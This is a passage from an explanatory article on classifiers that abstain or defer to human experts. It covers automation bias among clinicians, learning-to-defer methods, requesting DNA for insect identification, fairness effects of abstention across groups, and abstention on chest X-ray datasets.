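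Clinicians responded less well to abstention. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 of them to treat patients with acute respiratory failure using written case descriptions and X-rays. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. At random, they saw either the AI's predictions for all three diseases or a version with some predictions replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to imitate an imperfect system.

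The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold, and gives percentages.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. For these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The diseases with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily.

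The order of the cases could explain part of the increase, perhaps through tiredness. The patients without AI always came first, and both groups later missed treatments at almost the same rate. But experience also seems to matter. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, the share of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the AI deferred, compared with 13 among the other 181. This analysis was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians, older people and men.

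In the Serengeti study, the classifier withheld its whole answer, but here it withheld one prediction while showing others. A program that withholds only some predictions should probably list the unanswered questions as prominently as the answered ones.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not depend on who receives the deferred instance. Suppose a classifier is 60% likely to be right about one tumour and the available doctor is 55% likely, while for a second tumour the classifier is 90% likely to be right and the doctor 98%. Chow's rule with a threshold of 80% would defer the first tumour and label the second, but the opposite choices would lead to fewer errors on average. Learning to defer instead trains a system to hand over an instance when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right.

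Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as

L = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · (1 − r(x)) + 1(m ≠ y) · r(x) ]

Here h(x) is the classifier's label, m is the expert's, y is the true one, and r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. L is therefore the total error from the start of this section. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best system defers whenever

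probability that the expert is right ≥ probability of the most likely class

A developer can add the cost of the expert's time to the second term of L. If deferring always costs the same, however good the expert is, the rule reduces to Chow's.

Training cannot minimise L directly, because a count of errors changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag instead give the network one extra output, "defer", and minimise

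−log p(y) − 1(m = y) · log p(defer)

where softmax produces p over the classes and "defer" together. When the expert was wrong about a training example, only the first term remains, and the network learns the label as usual. When the expert was right, the second term also rewards deferring.

For instance, suppose 70% of tumours in some region are malignant and the doctor diagnoses 80% of the tumours there correctly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for "malignant", 0.17 for "benign" and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If the doctor is right about only 60%, they settle at 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system labels the tumour malignant. A loss that leads to the best rule in this way is called consistent.

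Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a limited classifier concentrate on instances that the expert handles badly. In 200 trials on artificial data, where a linear classifier could not fit two groups at once, joint training made the system 6.4 points more accurate on average than separate training.

Mozannar and Sontag also used CIFAR-10H, which records how about fifty people labelled each of 10,000 small pictures. They simulated an expert by drawing labels at random from these records. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. The other method in the table trains separate models of the classifier's and the expert's reliability and picks whichever is estimated to be more reliable. The expert's accuracy on deferred pictures can be calculated approximately from the other columns.

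| Method | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on its pictures | Expert's accuracy on deferred pictures | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | 51.7% | 99.2% | 93% | 96.3% |
| Separate models | 79.5% | 96.1% | 91% | 95.1% |

Learning to defer was 1.1 points more accurate than the expert alone and halved the expert's work. The separate models saved more work but were no more accurate than the expert. The benefit depends on the task. The two methods reached 92.9% and 92.4% in a test on offensive tweets, but the gap was almost 8 points in a test with only 2,000 training pictures.

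Later work covers several experts. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), an expert can be a person or another model, and the system weighs each one's accuracy against its cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a known fee for each consultation, so the best choice is the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee. Suppose a general radiologist has a 12% chance of error and no fee, a specialist has a 6% chance and a fee equivalent to 4%, and a panel has a 3% chance and a fee equivalent to 10%. The totals are 12%, 10% and 13%, so the system should send the scan to the specialist.

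A hospital's staff also changes, but *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that most earlier methods assume the same expert during training and use. Its method describes a new expert by a small set of that person's past decisions, so it also relies on past cases, but uses them to show what the expert gets right.

People may not make their best decisions with the most accurate model. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combined specialist models that were each less accurate than a standard model. In simulated teams, people working with the combination still made more correct decisions than those working with the standard model.

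All of these methods need reliable estimates of how well the expert will do. A system trained on decisions that doctors made alone will defer too often if doctors miss more treatments when they see that the AI has deferred.

### Requesting better evidence

Sometimes classifying an instance requires more information rather than a different judge. A photograph may not distinguish two similar insects, but their DNA usually will. Sequencing DNA costs money, and collecting it may require killing the insect. Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, built prototype networks that classify an insect from its photograph and request its DNA only when the photograph isn't enough.

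Their main method joins two ProtoPNets. One compares the photograph with prototype patches, and the other compares the DNA with prototype stretches of sequence. For each species, the final score is a weighted average of the two networks' scores. Before anyone collects DNA, the program does the following:

1. It computes the scores from the photograph.
2. It uses the photograph to predict what the DNA scores would be.
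3. It puts a margin of error around each predicted score, using conformal prediction on held-out insects.
4. It assumes the lowest plausible DNA score for the leading species and the highest for every other species.
5. If the leading species still wins, the program gives the label. Otherwise, it requests DNA.

Suppose the photograph counts for 60% of the final score and DNA for 40%. Species A scores 5 on the photograph and species B scores 2. Their predicted DNA scores are 4 and 3, each with a margin of 2. In the worst case for A, A gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 and B gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, so DNA would be unlikely to change the label. If B had scored 4 on the photograph, its total could reach 4.4, above A's 3.8, and the program would request DNA.

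Bahng and colleagues tested this on 516 insect species. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each species so that common species don't dominate.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Classified from the photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, photographs only | 79.06% | 100% |
| ProtoPNet, DNA only | 98.16% | 0% |
| Combined ProtoPNets, always using DNA | 97.57% | 0% |
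| Combined ProtoPNets, DNA on request | 97.32% | 40.26% |
| Prototype tree, stricter setting | 82.60% | 76.15% |
| Prototype tree, looser setting | 78.14% | 84.73% |

The combined network needed DNA for just under 60% of the insects and was 0.84 points less accurate than a network that used DNA for all of them. Adding photographs to DNA did not improve accuracy, so the combined network's only benefit is that fewer insects need to be sequenced.

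The prototype tree is less convincing. It mixes photographic and genetic prototypes and needs DNA only if the insect's path through the tree reaches a genetic prototype. It avoided DNA much more often, but in its looser setting it was less accurate than the ProtoPNet that used no DNA.

The margin of error covers only whether DNA would change the label, so if the photograph and the DNA both pointed to the wrong species, the program would have no reason to request DNA. The margins are also separate for each of the 516 species, which makes the stated 95% confidence too optimistic in theory. At nearly every setting tested, however, the program skipped useful DNA less often than its target allowed. A version with a rigorous margin covering all species jointly was so cautious that developers had to make it strongly favour photographs, and its accuracy fell about 12 points below that of the DNA-only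 ProtoPNet.

A hospital that scans every tumour could use the same approach to order biopsies only when they might change the diagnosis. Prototypes would show the doctor which parts of the scan supported the label, and the worst-case scores would show which rival diagnosis the biopsy would need to rule out.

### Unequal effects across groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while making a classifier less accurate for some groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the label. One contains chest X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain this fluid through a tube, so a network can learn to look for medical devices instead of fluid. It then does worst on patients with fluid and no device, who may be undiagnosed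 and untreated.

Abstention can make things worse. In an invented example, a classifier labels 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and then abstains whenever it is unsure.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 630 | 15 | 645 |
| Unsure and right | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| Unsure and wrong | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Confident and wrong | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 85% | 40% | 80.5% |
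| Accuracy with abstention | 93.3% | 33.3% | 89.6% |

Average accuracy rises by 9 points, but accuracy in group B falls by almost 7. The misleading feature leads the classifier to make wrong predictions with high confidence for many patients in group B, so abstaining on low-confidence predictions removes a larger share of the group's correct predictions than of its wrong ones.

Jones and colleagues describe this using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold removes the predictions whose margins are closest to zero. They prove that if a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy for that group when the classifier is right at least half the time before abstaining, and lowers it otherwise.

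This matches their results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training set. The network labelled fewer than half of them correctly, and its accuracy on them fell further as it abstained more.

The accuracy gap between groups can also widen when accuracy improves for every group. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy on the worst group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20.

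Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong labels but abstains without favouring any group. In the invented example, the hypothetical classifier would keep 80% of the right labels and 38% of the wrong ones in both groups, and accuracy in group B would rise to 58%. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than their hypothetical counterparts.

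Their remedy is to make the groups more equal before adding abstention. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to minimise its loss on whichever group is currently doing worst. After this training, abstaining consistently improved accuracy on the worst group, at about the rate of the imaginary classifier, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

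A classifier that is equally accurate for two groups can still abstain more often on one of them. In the invented example, it labels 75% of group A but only 45% of group B. Group B benefits if deferral means seeing a better doctor, but suffers if it means waiting a month. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities.

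*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes labelling a small subgroup in line with the larger groups it belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This protects small groups from constant referral, but it could mislabel a small group that differs from the larger ones. The classifier in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* instead withholds predictions that may be unfair and explains why, so that a human reviewer can decide whether to override them.

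The person who receives the deferred instances also affects fairness. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 22.6 percentage points. A simulated expert had a gap of only 3 points. Yet when a system chose between them by confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. This can happen because the system defers different kinds of tweets from the two groups. With a different expert, who made more mistakes on tweets not in African-American English, the gap shrank to 15.1 points. Developers therefore have to measure the fairness of the whole system, because they can't infer it from the fairness of its parts.

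### Abstention on chest X-rays

Abstention rates also vary between diseases and hospitals. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect four conditions and made it abstain when its probability for a condition was too close to 50%. The table shows the percentage of predictions it withheld on three public collections of X-rays. The figures in brackets are the AUROC (in per cent) for detecting the condition before and after abstention.

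| Condition | Share of all X-rays | PadChest | NIH ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 9.7% | 15.5 (77.2 → 78.1) | 25.2 (68.7 → 70.9) | 2.9 (82.7 → 83.2) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 7.6% | 36.0 (89.0 → 88.6) | 45.7 (80.9 → 78.6) | 3.0 (90.7 → 91.1) |
| Fluid in the lungs | 1.6% | 15.0 (75.6 → 78.8) | 29.4 (69.1 → 67.9) | 0.9 (75.2 → 75.4) |
| Consolidation | 2.1% | 25.1 (80.7 → 80.9) | 43.0 (73.3 → 68.0) | 1.7 (82.9 → 83.0) |

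Abstention improved the ranking in eight of the twelve cases and worsened it in four, three of them in the NIH collection. For consolidation in that collection, the network withheld 43% of its predictions, and its ranking of the remaining patients was 5 points worse than its ranking of all patients.

Aperstein and colleagues report that in all three collections the network abstained most often on fluid around the lungs, the second most common condition. In two of them, it abstained least often on fluid in the lungs, the rarest. These results don't support their suggestion that the network abstains more on rare conditions because it has fewer examples to learn from.

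The differences between collections partly reflect the thresholds. For fluid around the lungs, the network abstained when its predicted probability was between about 34% and 66% on the NIH X-rays, but only between 46% and 54% on the MIMIC X-rays. A comparison at equal thresholds would show more clearly which X-rays were difficult for it to classify. The study did not have radiologists read the withheld X-rays, so its results don't show the total error after deferral. It also did not compare demographic groups.

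The people who receive the deferred cases may get many more than they planned for. By default, the method chooses thresholds that withhold no more than 25% of predictions on the calibration data. On new NIH X-rays, it withheld nearly 46% of its predictions about fluid around the lungs. A radiology department that had planned to handle a quarter of these readings would have received almost twice as many.
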